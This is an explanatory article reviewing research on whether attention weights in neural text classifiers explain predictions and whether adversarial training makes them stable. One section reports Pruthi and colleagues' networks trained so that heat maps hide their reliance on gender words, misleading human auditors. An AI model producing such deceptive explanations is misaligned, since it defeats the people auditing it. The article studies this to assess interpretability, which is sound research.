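# Can adversarial training make attention weights stable and interpretable?

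## What are attention weights, and why disturb them during training?

Attention weights are numbers, one per input word, that a neural network computes to set how much each word counts in a weighted sum. The network makes its prediction from that sum. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, they look like shares of importance, and many people read them as an explanation. They might say, for example, that a classifier labelled a film review negative because most of its weight fell on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace (2019) cast doubt on that reading in *Attention is not Explanation* by showing that one can often change a trained network's weights a great deal while its prediction stays almost the same.

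*Attention Meets Perturbations* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) introduced two methods based on adversarial training (AT), Attention AT and Attention iAT, where the "i" stands for "interpretable". At each training step, they add a small, deliberately harmful disturbance to the numbers from which the network computes its attention weights, and the network learns to predict correctly despite it. Both methods need labelled examples. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021; published in a journal in November 2022) removed that requirement with Attention VAT and Attention iVAT. Kitada and Iyatomi claim that all four methods improve predictions and produce weights that explain more. The question is whether the weights become more stable and informative, or whether the training mainly makes predictions less sensitive to them.

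### The recurrent attention model

Attention was first developed for machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems encoded each source sentence as a single fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences grew longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that instead keeps one vector per source word and computes a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. Text classifiers later used a simpler form of attention, with a single weighted average for the whole text. Jain and Wallace experimented on one such classifier, and Kitada and Iyatomi adopted it from them, so most of the evidence concerns this one design.

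The network first replaces the $t$-th word in a text of $T$ words with its word embedding $w_t$, a list of $d$ numbers that it learns during training. An encoder, which is a bidirectional recurrent network, then reads the embeddings. One half reads from the first word to the last and the other from the last to the first, and each half updates a running state at every word. Kitada and Iyatomi abbreviate this as $h_t = \mathrm{Enc}(w_t, h_{t-1})$. Joining the forward and backward states at position $t$ gives the hidden state $h_t$, a vector of $m$ numbers that describes the word and its surroundings.

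Next comes the attention score, one plain number per word:

$$\tilde a_t = c^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$$

The matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ are parameters that the network learns. The function tanh squeezes every entry of $W h_t + b$ into the range from −1 to 1, and the product with $c$ collapses the result into a single value, which may be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

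$$a_t = \frac{\exp(\tilde a_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(\tilde a_k)}$$

If three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax gives them attention weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Moving one point from the first word's score to the second's changes the weights to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The softmax returns positive weights that sum to one whatever the scores are, so the scores are a convenient place to add a disturbance. Papers in this field often use "attention score" and "attention weight" interchangeably, but the difference matters here because Kitada and Iyatomi disturb the score.

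Finally, the network computes the weighted sum $h_a = \sum_{t} a_t h_t$ and passes it through an output layer, $\hat y = \sigma(\mathrm{Dec}(h_a))$. Dec is a dense layer of learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts its output into probabilities for the possible labels. For tasks that involve two texts, such as a paragraph and a question about it, the network encodes both and adds a term from the question's final hidden state to the score of each word in the paragraph.

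This network has a single attention mechanism, near its output, whereas a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has many stacked in layers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that the debate over attention as explanation has mostly been about the simpler recurrent classifiers. Kitada and Iyatomi left transformers to future work.

### Why people read the weights as a heat map

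Bahdanau and colleagues already plotted their weights as grey squares, with the source words along one side and the translation along the other. The weights fell where a translator would expect. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, for example, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further along. A classifier has only one row of weights, so shading the words of the text itself gives a heat map.

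Attention heat maps are appealing because they need no further method, since the network already computes the weights to make its prediction. Kitada (2023), in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, adds that attention in recurrent networks generally sits just before the last layer, so training pushes the weights to emphasise whatever contributes to the final prediction.

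The equations give some reason for caution, though. The weight $a_t$ belongs to the hidden state at position $t$, and that state contains information about the other words too. A large weight at "waste" is strictly a weight on a summary of "waste" and its context, and Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing is what loosens the tie between weights and words. There is also the output layer. If it computes a simple product with a parameter vector $\theta$, its value before $\sigma$ is

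$$\theta \cdot h_a = \sum_t a_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

so the contribution of a position is its weight times $\theta \cdot h_t$. A heavily weighted word contributes next to nothing if $\theta \cdot h_t$ is near zero. And if $\theta \cdot h_t$ happens to be about equal for all the words, every possible set of weights produces about the same prediction.

So a heat map can look right and still misdescribe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore asked researchers to distinguish faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model used, from plausibility, which is how far it agrees with what people consider the relevant evidence. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a bad review is plausible even before anyone checks how the network used the word. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant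 will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that never took place, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes both points from them.

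### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The idea behind adversarial training comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and altered them so slightly that the change was hard to see. The network labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples, and used an optimisation procedure to search for the alterations that did the most harm. Random noise is far less damaging. On images of handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when noise made the digits barely readable, but optimised changes about one sixteenth that size made it wrong on every image.

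*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear unit to explain how small input changes can have a large effect. The unit multiplies $n$ inputs by $n$ weights and adds up the products. If each input changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore increases with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only $\epsilon$. Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out.

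The disturbance must be limited in size, because otherwise the most harmful disturbance of a picture would be to swap it for another picture. The researcher therefore fixes a bound $\epsilon$ and looks for the disturbance within it that most increases the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. The gradient of the loss gives an approximate answer in a single computation. Adversarial training repeats this at every training step. It finds the worst small disturbance for the current network, then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the right answer on both the clean and the disturbed input. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise under the same bound left the error at 86% or above.

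Words are discrete, so a word such as "good" cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, solved this problem by adding the disturbance to the word embeddings, a method now known as Word AT. They also used virtual adversarial training (VAT), which looks for the small disturbance that most changes the model's own predicted distribution. This does not require the correct label, so VAT can learn from unlabelled text. VAT reduced the error on a standard set of film reviews from 7.39% to about 5.9%.

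Miyato and colleagues offered disturbing embeddings only as regularisation, a way to keep a network from fitting the quirks of its training examples. They did not present it as a defence against attacks, because a disturbed embedding corresponds to no actual word and an attacker has no access to the embedding layer. An attack on attention scores is even less plausible, since they exist only inside the network. Training against disturbances to them is therefore worthwhile only if it improves accuracy or the quality of the weights.

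From the beginning, researchers were unsure whether to disturb the inside of a network at all. Szegedy and colleagues found in early trials that adversarial examples for the higher layers helped training more than those for the input, but Goodfellow and colleagues usually found the reverse. When Goodfellow's group disturbed hidden units whose values had no upper limit, training made those values so large that a disturbance of fixed size no longer mattered. Something similar could happen with attention scores, since a network can inflate them by increasing $c$.

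### Two uses of the word "adversarial"

In adversarial training, researchers disturb a network to make it resistant to such disturbances. The 2019 papers on attention also use the word "adversarial", but for an attempt to find misleading attention weights. Jain and Wallace take a trained network, hold its parameters fixed, and search for attention weights for each text that differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction essentially unchanged. They call the result adversarial attention. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasize "waste" and the new ones emphasize "was", but the network outputs 0.01 with both.

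Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no actual network had produced those weights. They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They called this adversarial attention training and used it to find out whether a network with misleading attention can exist. Kitada and Iyatomi's adversarial training for attention has a similar name but a different aim, which is to make attention robust.

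The notation can be confusing because $\epsilon$ is used in two ways. In adversarial training, it limits the disturbance, and the goal is to find the disturbance that raises the loss most. Jain and Wallace use it to limit the change in the output while they search for the largest change in attention.

### What "stable" can mean

Stable attention can mean that perturbing the attention barely changes the prediction. Attention AT trains directly for this property, which is a form of prediction stability and concerns the output rather than the weights.

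The claim may also be that the weights themselves hardly move when the input changes in an unimportant way. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give the example of "This film is just plain horrible", which an ordinarily trained classifier rated 99.9% negative. When they replaced "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible", the heat map shifted and the classifier rated the sentence 59.2% positive.

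Attention weights may also depend on the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same architecture from eight seeds to see how much its attention weights vary by chance alone. If two equally accurate copies of a network highlight different words in the same sentence, a reader has little reason to trust either heat map as an account of the task. Attention stability therefore covers steadiness across seeds as well as under changed inputs.

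A prediction's stability needs separate tests for disturbed attention, new seeds and altered inputs. Hu and colleagues argue that the first kind of stability indirectly indicates the other two, but this does not follow from the equations. If $\theta \cdot h_t$ is the same for every word of a text, no change in attention affects the prediction. The text therefore does not push training toward any particular set of attention weights, and the seed might well determine them.

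### Why disturb the attention scores?

Adversarial training had already helped when Miyato and colleagues applied it to embeddings (Word AT), and Kitada and Iyatomi reason by analogy with that method. An attention weight carries information about a word's importance, so Kitada and Iyatomi regard it as a higher-order feature than the embedding and expected the network to learn more from disturbing it. They were also motivated by the 2019 result, which they took to show that attention is vulnerable to disturbances.

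That second motive rests on a doubtful reading of Jain and Wallace. Kitada credits them with finding that small disturbances of attention cause unintended changes in the prediction, but their main finding was close to the opposite. In the film review above, randomly shuffling the attention weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They saw the same pattern across their datasets, with a few exceptions, such as patients whose records showed clear signs of diabetes. Jain and Wallace objected that predictions depended too little on the weights for the weights to explain the predictions.

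A network can learn to stay accurate under Attention AT's disturbances by depending even less on its attention weights, which would strengthen Jain and Wallace's objection. It can also push the scores of important and unimportant words so far apart that a small disturbance barely changes the weights, and a heat map from such a network would at least be sharper. We can't tell from good accuracy under disturbance which of these has happened.

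## Do ordinary attention weights explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace tested two expectations about vanilla attention, meaning attention trained in the ordinary way. If the weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other estimates of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently for recurrent classifiers. Most of the later dispute is about the second expectation.

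### Agreement with other estimates of importance

Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) as the recurrent encoder. They trained it on seven classification datasets, four question-answering datasets and SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They estimated the importance of every word in two ways. Gradient importance measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They compared the word ranking from each measure with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

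| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
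| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (three sets of simple questions) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Each entry is the mean τ over the test texts, and a range covers the separate labels or tasks. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The recurrent network's weights therefore carry a little information about importance, but almost none for the hockey and baseball posts.

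The last column shows results for a simpler network that passes each word embedding through a layer separately, so no hidden state contains information about neighbouring words. Agreement is much higher for this network, partly because of its structure. When the attention is held fixed, a word can affect the output only through its own term $a_t h_t$, so its gradient contains $a_t$ as a factor. In a recurrent network, the word also affects the hidden states at other positions, which have their own attention weights.

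Noise may lower τ on long texts such as hospital records, where most words are irrelevant and their order in any ranking is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace accept this, but they point out that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance. Those two measures correlated with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI as the one exception for leave-one-out. The averaging encoder also had a τ with leave-one-out importance about 0.375 higher than the recurrent one, which noise alone would not explain. Attention may still pick out the few most important words correctly and misrank only the rest.

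Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about a network, and they admit that nobody can say exactly how strong the correlation should be. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and instead criticized the experiments with altered weights.

### Shuffled weights and the search for alternatives

In the simpler of those experiments, Jain and Wallace left the hidden states alone and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. They recorded the median change in the prediction, measured as total variation distance (TVD). In many texts, the shuffling made little difference even though a single word had a large weight and a reader of the heat map would have credited that word with the prediction.

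They then searched for the most misleading weights they could find. Writing $a$ for the original weights and $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(k)}$ for the alternatives, the search maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[a^{(i)}, a] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[a^{(i)}, a^{(j)}]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat y(a^{(i)}), \hat y(a)] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of weights that cannot exceed 0.69. The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights, and the second pushes them away from one another. Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and to 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers, so small changes in each add up. In practice, they used a gradient-based optimiser with a heavy penalty for exceeding $\epsilon$.

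For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was near the maximum of 0.69, at which the two sets barely overlap. Alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original weights were concentrated on one word. The records of patients diagnosed with diabetes were again an exception. Jain and Wallace suppose that a few words in these records clearly indicate the diagnosis, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. The records without the diagnosis contain no such words, and almost any weights led to the same prediction.

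Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention offers *an* explanation, and that finding another does not refute it. They also expected many combinations of weights to give the same result, because an average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single number. Algebra supports this. If the output layer is a simple product with a parameter vector, keeping the output constant imposes one equation on the weights, and making them sum to one imposes another. That leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can move slightly without changing the prediction.

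Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection. They granted that a network might have several sufficient reasons for a prediction, but thought its attention should then highlight all of them. Some of their alternatives do look like second reasons. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that in the question-answering examples, the search tended to move the weight to another occurrence of the correct word. One bAbI text reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Moving weight from one "garden" to the other hardly gives a different explanation of the answer. In the film review, however, the weight moved from "waste" to "was", which isn't a reason for a bad rating.

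The other objection is that changing attention after training breaks the network's link between weights and words. Training adjusts the attention parameters together with the rest of the network, and the same parameters have to produce weights for every text. Jain and Wallace discarded these parameters and chose new weights for each text separately. Their search doesn't guarantee that any one setting of the parameters could produce all of those weights, and they conceded that the parameters might make the alternative weights unlikely.

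This is a good reason not to call the alternative heat maps equally valid explanations of the original network. It is a weaker objection to the narrower finding that the output barely depends on the weights, because the output layer is part of the original network and produces nearly the same output from very different weighted sums.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, worked independently of Jain and Wallace and tested a weaker claim. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, not whether each hidden state represents its word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the output layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink to sizes that did not occur in training.

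Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews on five- or ten-point scales. Some networks computed attention over all the words of a text. Hierarchical networks first combined the words of each sentence into one vector and then computed attention over the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer.

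The first test compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. Removing the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect on the output distribution, and most exceptions were near ties. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the hierarchical recurrent networks, only about 8 to 12% of the texts had a decision that changed when the highest weight was removed but not when the random one was. In 84 to 90%, neither removal changed the decision, although these networks typically assigned weights to ten or fewer sentences.

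Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is partly responsible. In a question about sport, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic. The sentence with the highest weight can then be a good explanation even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged, so the single removals are weak evidence against attention. They therefore removed weights one after another, in a fixed order, until the decision changed. If attention ranks the hidden states well, removing the highest weights first should change the decision after only a few removals.

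They compared that order with three others: a random order, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight. The attention order often did better than the random order but usually worse than the gradient order. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In ten of them, it needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts.

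Ordering positions by the product of gradient and weight was often slightly better still, and the equation for the output layer suggests why. In a two-label classifier, the gradient with respect to $a_t$ is proportional to $\theta \cdot h_t$, so multiplying it by the weight gives a value proportional to the position's actual contribution, $a_t(\theta \cdot h_t)$.

In 14 of 24 networks, however, the first removal changed the decision less often with the gradient than with attention. The gradient's advantage came from texts that needed several removals. Reading only the darkest word on a heat map is therefore somewhat more reliable than reading the whole pattern.

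Serrano and Smith were most surprised by how many weights they had to remove to change a prediction. In the networks with attention over words, a text usually has hundreds of weights, of which only a few are large. Yet for some combinations of network and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their predicted label until nearly every weight was gone. In those cases, an explanation would often need to include hundreds of words, which is too many to be of much use to a reader even if the explanation is correct.

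They suspected the recurrent encoder, because it can spread the evidence from a few words over the hidden states of many others. When they replaced it with a convolutional encoder, which lets each word affect only its two neighbours on either side, decisions changed after far fewer attention weights were removed. With no encoder, the share of weights they had to remove to change a decision fell sharply, and attention ranked the positions about as well as the gradient or better. The comparison is imperfect because random removals also changed decisions sooner, which means that the decisions themselves had become more fragile. Removing the encoder also lowered accuracy by three to six points in the networks with attention over words.

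### Does the network need its attention?

After raising their objections, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the network on the binary classification datasets with every attention weight fixed at $1/T$, so that it took a plain average of the hidden states. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. It fell more on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879), Anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and Diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

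If a network performs as well without learned attention, its attention weights are a poor explanation of its predictions, and altering them proves little. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore excluded the two news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case. This removes the weakest of Jain and Wallace's correlations, the one for hockey and baseball, but those on the remaining datasets are still no higher than 0.47.

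They also checked how unusual the alternative weights were by measuring how much attention weights differ between networks trained from different random seeds. On SST the weights hardly changed from seed to seed. They varied a good deal on the Diabetes records without the diagnosis, so a large divergence there is weaker evidence of manipulation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether trained weights contain anything useful. They built a small network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, then combines the results using attention weights. They tried four sets of weights: equal weights, weights the small network learned itself, weights from the trained LSTM, and weights from an LSTM they had trained to produce misleading attention.

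| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to diverge | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network had higher F1 scores on all four datasets when it used the ordinary LSTM's weights than when it learned its own. The LSTM's weights therefore cannot be arbitrary. They contain information about which words matter for the task, and another network can use that information.

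The diverging LSTM was their answer to their own complaint about detached weights. For each text, they trained it to minimise

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y', \hat y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a' \,\|\, a)$$

where $\hat y$ and $a$ are the ordinary network's prediction and attention weights, and $\hat y'$ and $a'$ are those of the new network. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much the new network gains from moving its attention away. Since one set of parameters has to serve all the texts, this network has far less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search.

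Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless trained networks whose weights differed from the original ones by an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51, with F1 scores as good as before on all four datasets and predictions that moved by 0.014 to 0.036 on average. On IMDB, the F1 score was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615, but on Diabetes a similar divergence lowered it to 0.690, below that of the network with equal weights. For any given change in predictions, the trained networks diverged less than the weights found text by text. The earlier search had therefore made attention seem easier to manipulate than it is, although the problem was real.

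Wiegreffe and Pinter put more emphasis on the bottom row of the table. The diverging weights were poor guides for the small network except on Anemia, and they attribute that exception to the large share of positive examples and a few highly predictive words. They argue that the diverging weights are not equally good alternatives, because they lack information about the data that the model picked up in ordinary training.

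That conclusion is fair if the weights are taken as a description of the task, but the same result is evidence against using them to explain the LSTM's own predictions. The diverging IMDB network in the bottom row had an F1 score of 0.905, while the small network scored only 0.700 with that network's weights. So the LSTM architecture can classify reviews just as well with attention that misses the important words, presumably because the hidden states at the remaining positions also contain the evidence. If so, good predictions don't show that the heat map is accurate, and an ordinary network's weights may point to the right words without the prediction depending on them.

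Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what someone wants from an explanation. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but that anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" should hesitate. In a 2020 AIhub summary, *explaining machine learning models for natural language*, they warned against a single verdict on attention and recommended testing it separately for each task.

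### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, shared the complaint that earlier researchers had altered weights after training. They therefore trained networks whose own weights would mislead an auditor, by choosing a set $I$ of words that the attention should avoid and adding a penalty to the loss:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} a_t\Big)$$

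The penalty is zero when the listed words receive no attention weight and grows without limit as their share of the weight approaches 100%. It does not discourage the network from using these words in other ways.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using their short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data so that gender became a useful clue. A recurrent classifier reached 96.4% accuracy with 50.3% of its attention on gender words such as "Ms." and "she". After training with the penalty, that share fell to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A classifier that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised network must still have used them. In a second task, where the labels depended entirely on the pronouns in a biography, the penalty reduced the pronouns' share of attention from 96.8% to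 less than a millionth of a percent, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

Pruthi and colleagues then tested how the information still reached the prediction. When they set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero, the pronoun classifier still labelled more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent encoder had already copied the information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. A classifier with attention directly over the embeddings has no such encoder, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. During training, it had got around the penalty by making the pronouns' embedding vectors much longer, so that a tiny weight times a long vector still made a sizeable contribution.

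Penalising attention to relevant words sometimes reduced accuracy. When Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review itself, the recurrent network's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%. They speculate that the network was too small to both predict accurately and keep its attention off the review.

They also asked three graduate students to judge heat maps from the surgeon and physician classifiers, 50 for each of three kinds of attention. With ordinary attention, the students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the penalised attention, the figure was 0%, although the network relied on gender just as before. The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The penalised heat maps scored 2.67, close to the 3.00 for the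 ordinary ones. Heat maps from a network trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the influence of gender, but they scored only 1.00 because most of their weight fell on one uninformative word. Three judges are very few, even though they agreed almost perfectly. Still, the penalised heat maps are a clear example of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to deceive, so their results most directly undermine audits that rely on heat maps from a company that controls the training. They leave open whether vanilla weights, which are not trained to deceive, provide some insight. But a recurrent encoder can spread evidence across positions without any intent to deceive, and Serrano and Smith inferred the same spreading from networks trained in the usual way. The meaning of the weights also depends on the training objective. Attention AT changes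 that objective, so we can't assume its weights mean what vanilla weights mean.

### How much information do the highly weighted states contain?

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) gave a more favourable assessment in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. Like Serrano and Smith, they examined hidden states instead of words. They measured mutual information, which is how much one can learn about the network's output from knowing the hidden state.

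They collected the hidden state with the highest weight from every test text, then the state with the second-highest weight, and so on. To make the states countable, they sorted them into 50 to 200 clusters, then estimated the mutual information between cluster and output for each rank. They compared the order of the ranks with the order of the information, using a version of Kendall's τ that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily. A value of 1 means that the two orders match exactly, so states at higher-weighted ranks are always more informative.

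A bidirectional LSTM with the attention formula used by Jain and Wallace and by Kitada and Iyatomi had the highest average correlation, 0.92. Over all encoders, the same formula averaged 0.80, compared with 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, which computes the score as a plain product of vectors. When Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and retrained only the attention, the correlation stayed as high or rose slightly. When they froze the attention and retrained the rest, the correlation fell on every dataset, by 0.07 to 1.70. They conclude that this kind of attention learns to find informative states, and the encoder does not simply move information to wherever the weights are large.

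The value of 0.92 measures something different from the 0.05 to 0.47 that Jain and Wallace found for recurrent networks on mostly the same datasets, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Wen and colleagues pool all the texts at each rank, so their result does not guarantee that the word with the highest attention weight in a given review marks its most informative state. An informative state may also get its information from words elsewhere in the text. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since their analysis connects the output to the last hidden layer but not to the input. Mutual information also measures only what a state contains, and the output layer may use little of that information.

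Wen and colleagues also tested misleading attention by training diverging networks with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. The correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, which they take as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation. On AG News, however, the two networks' attention weights differed by a JSD of 0.664, close to the maximum, yet both sets scored nearly equally high. The measure therefore can't be used to decide which of two almost disjoint heat maps for the same texts to believe.

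They found that the correlation tended to be lower in networks whose weights were nearly equal. To make the weights more uneven, they replaced the softmax with a randomised variant, the Gumbel-softmax, at a setting that favours large differences. The correlation then rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 network configurations. So if Attention AT pushes the scores of different words apart, the resulting weights may rank the hidden states better, though they may not reveal more about the words themselves.

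Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, examined tasks in which the output depends on only a small, unknown part of the input. They identified several ways a network can be accurate while its attention selects the wrong part, and found that training does produce such networks. Methods that encourage sparse attention, with most weights at or near zero, reduced this problem.

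### Where the link is weak and where it is strong

Nearly all the negative results come from classifying a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) thought this choice of task explained the results, and in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* they compared single-text classification with sentence-pair tasks, question answering and translation. On single texts, training and testing with equal weights lowered accuracy by about half a point on average, while shuffling the learned weights at test time lowered it by 4.2 points, still a small drop. On SNLI, a sentence-pair task, equal weights lowered accuracy by 41.8 points, from 75.7%. In English-to-German translation, equal weights lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) by 10.4 points, from 31.3, and shuffling the weights lowered it by 29.7 points.

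Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the attention score depends on. With a single text, the score at each position depends only on the hidden state there, so the weight acts as a gate that scales the state up or down. They argue that such a gate should not be called attention and does not reflect the reasons for a prediction. With two texts, the score also depends on the question or the second sentence.

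In the sentence-pair classifiers, the second sentence reaches the output layer only through the attention scores. With equal weights, the network has to predict whether one sentence follows from the other without any information about the second, and its accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would give. The drop in accuracy shows that the network needs the information carried by attention, but not that a large weight marks an important word. In Jain and Wallace's results, the correlations for question answering are no better than those for film reviews. On SNLI, the correlations with gradients are about the same as for film reviews, and those with leave-one-out importance are somewhat higher but still below 0.45.

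Gating cannot be the main reason for the weak results on single texts either. Attention is also a gate, by the same definition, in Jain and Wallace's averaging network, where its correlation with gradients on single texts was between 0.65 and 0.81. That network differs from the recurrent one in that its hidden states do not combine information from different words.

Translation is the task that most clearly needs attention, but even there the weights need not fall on the words a translator would align. When Pruthi and colleagues used their penalty to reduce the weight on aligned words from 20.6% to 7.0%, the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7, compared with 18.5 for equal weights.

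The link between attention weights and individual words is weakest in recurrent networks that classify a single text, especially where a plain average of the hidden states would work almost as well as attention. The link is much stronger when the encoder mixes words little or not at all, and in detection tasks such as Diabetes when a few telltale words are present. Question answering, sentence-pair tasks and translation fall in between, because the output depends heavily on attention but the weights are an unreliable guide to individual words. In recurrent networks, the weights rank hidden states better than they rank words, at least on average over many texts.

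These results date from 2019 to 2022 and come mostly from small networks with one layer of attention, tested almost entirely on English text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) is still cautious, treating attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers have to check by intervening in the network.

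## How are the interpretability and stability of attention measured?

Researchers have not agreed on one measure of interpretability or of stability, so the case for adversarial training depends partly on the measure used. Kitada and Iyatomi correlate attention weights with gradients. Hu and colleagues delete or perturb the words that attention highlights, and measure stability separately. Others compare attention heat maps with the words that people highlight.

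### Correlation with gradients

The gradient importance of the $t$-th word is

$$g_t = \left\| \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial w_t} \right\|_2$$

where $w_t$ is the word's embedding and $s_y$ is the network's output for the predicted label. Some researchers use the loss instead of $s_y$. A large $g_t$ means that a tiny change in the embedding can move the output a lot. Every word of a text then has an attention weight $a_t$ and a gradient importance $g_t$, and a correlation coefficient summarises how well the two agree.

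Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace used, depends only on order. If $C$ pairs of words have the same order in both lists and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

Pearson's $r$, which Kitada and Iyatomi used, depends on the values themselves:

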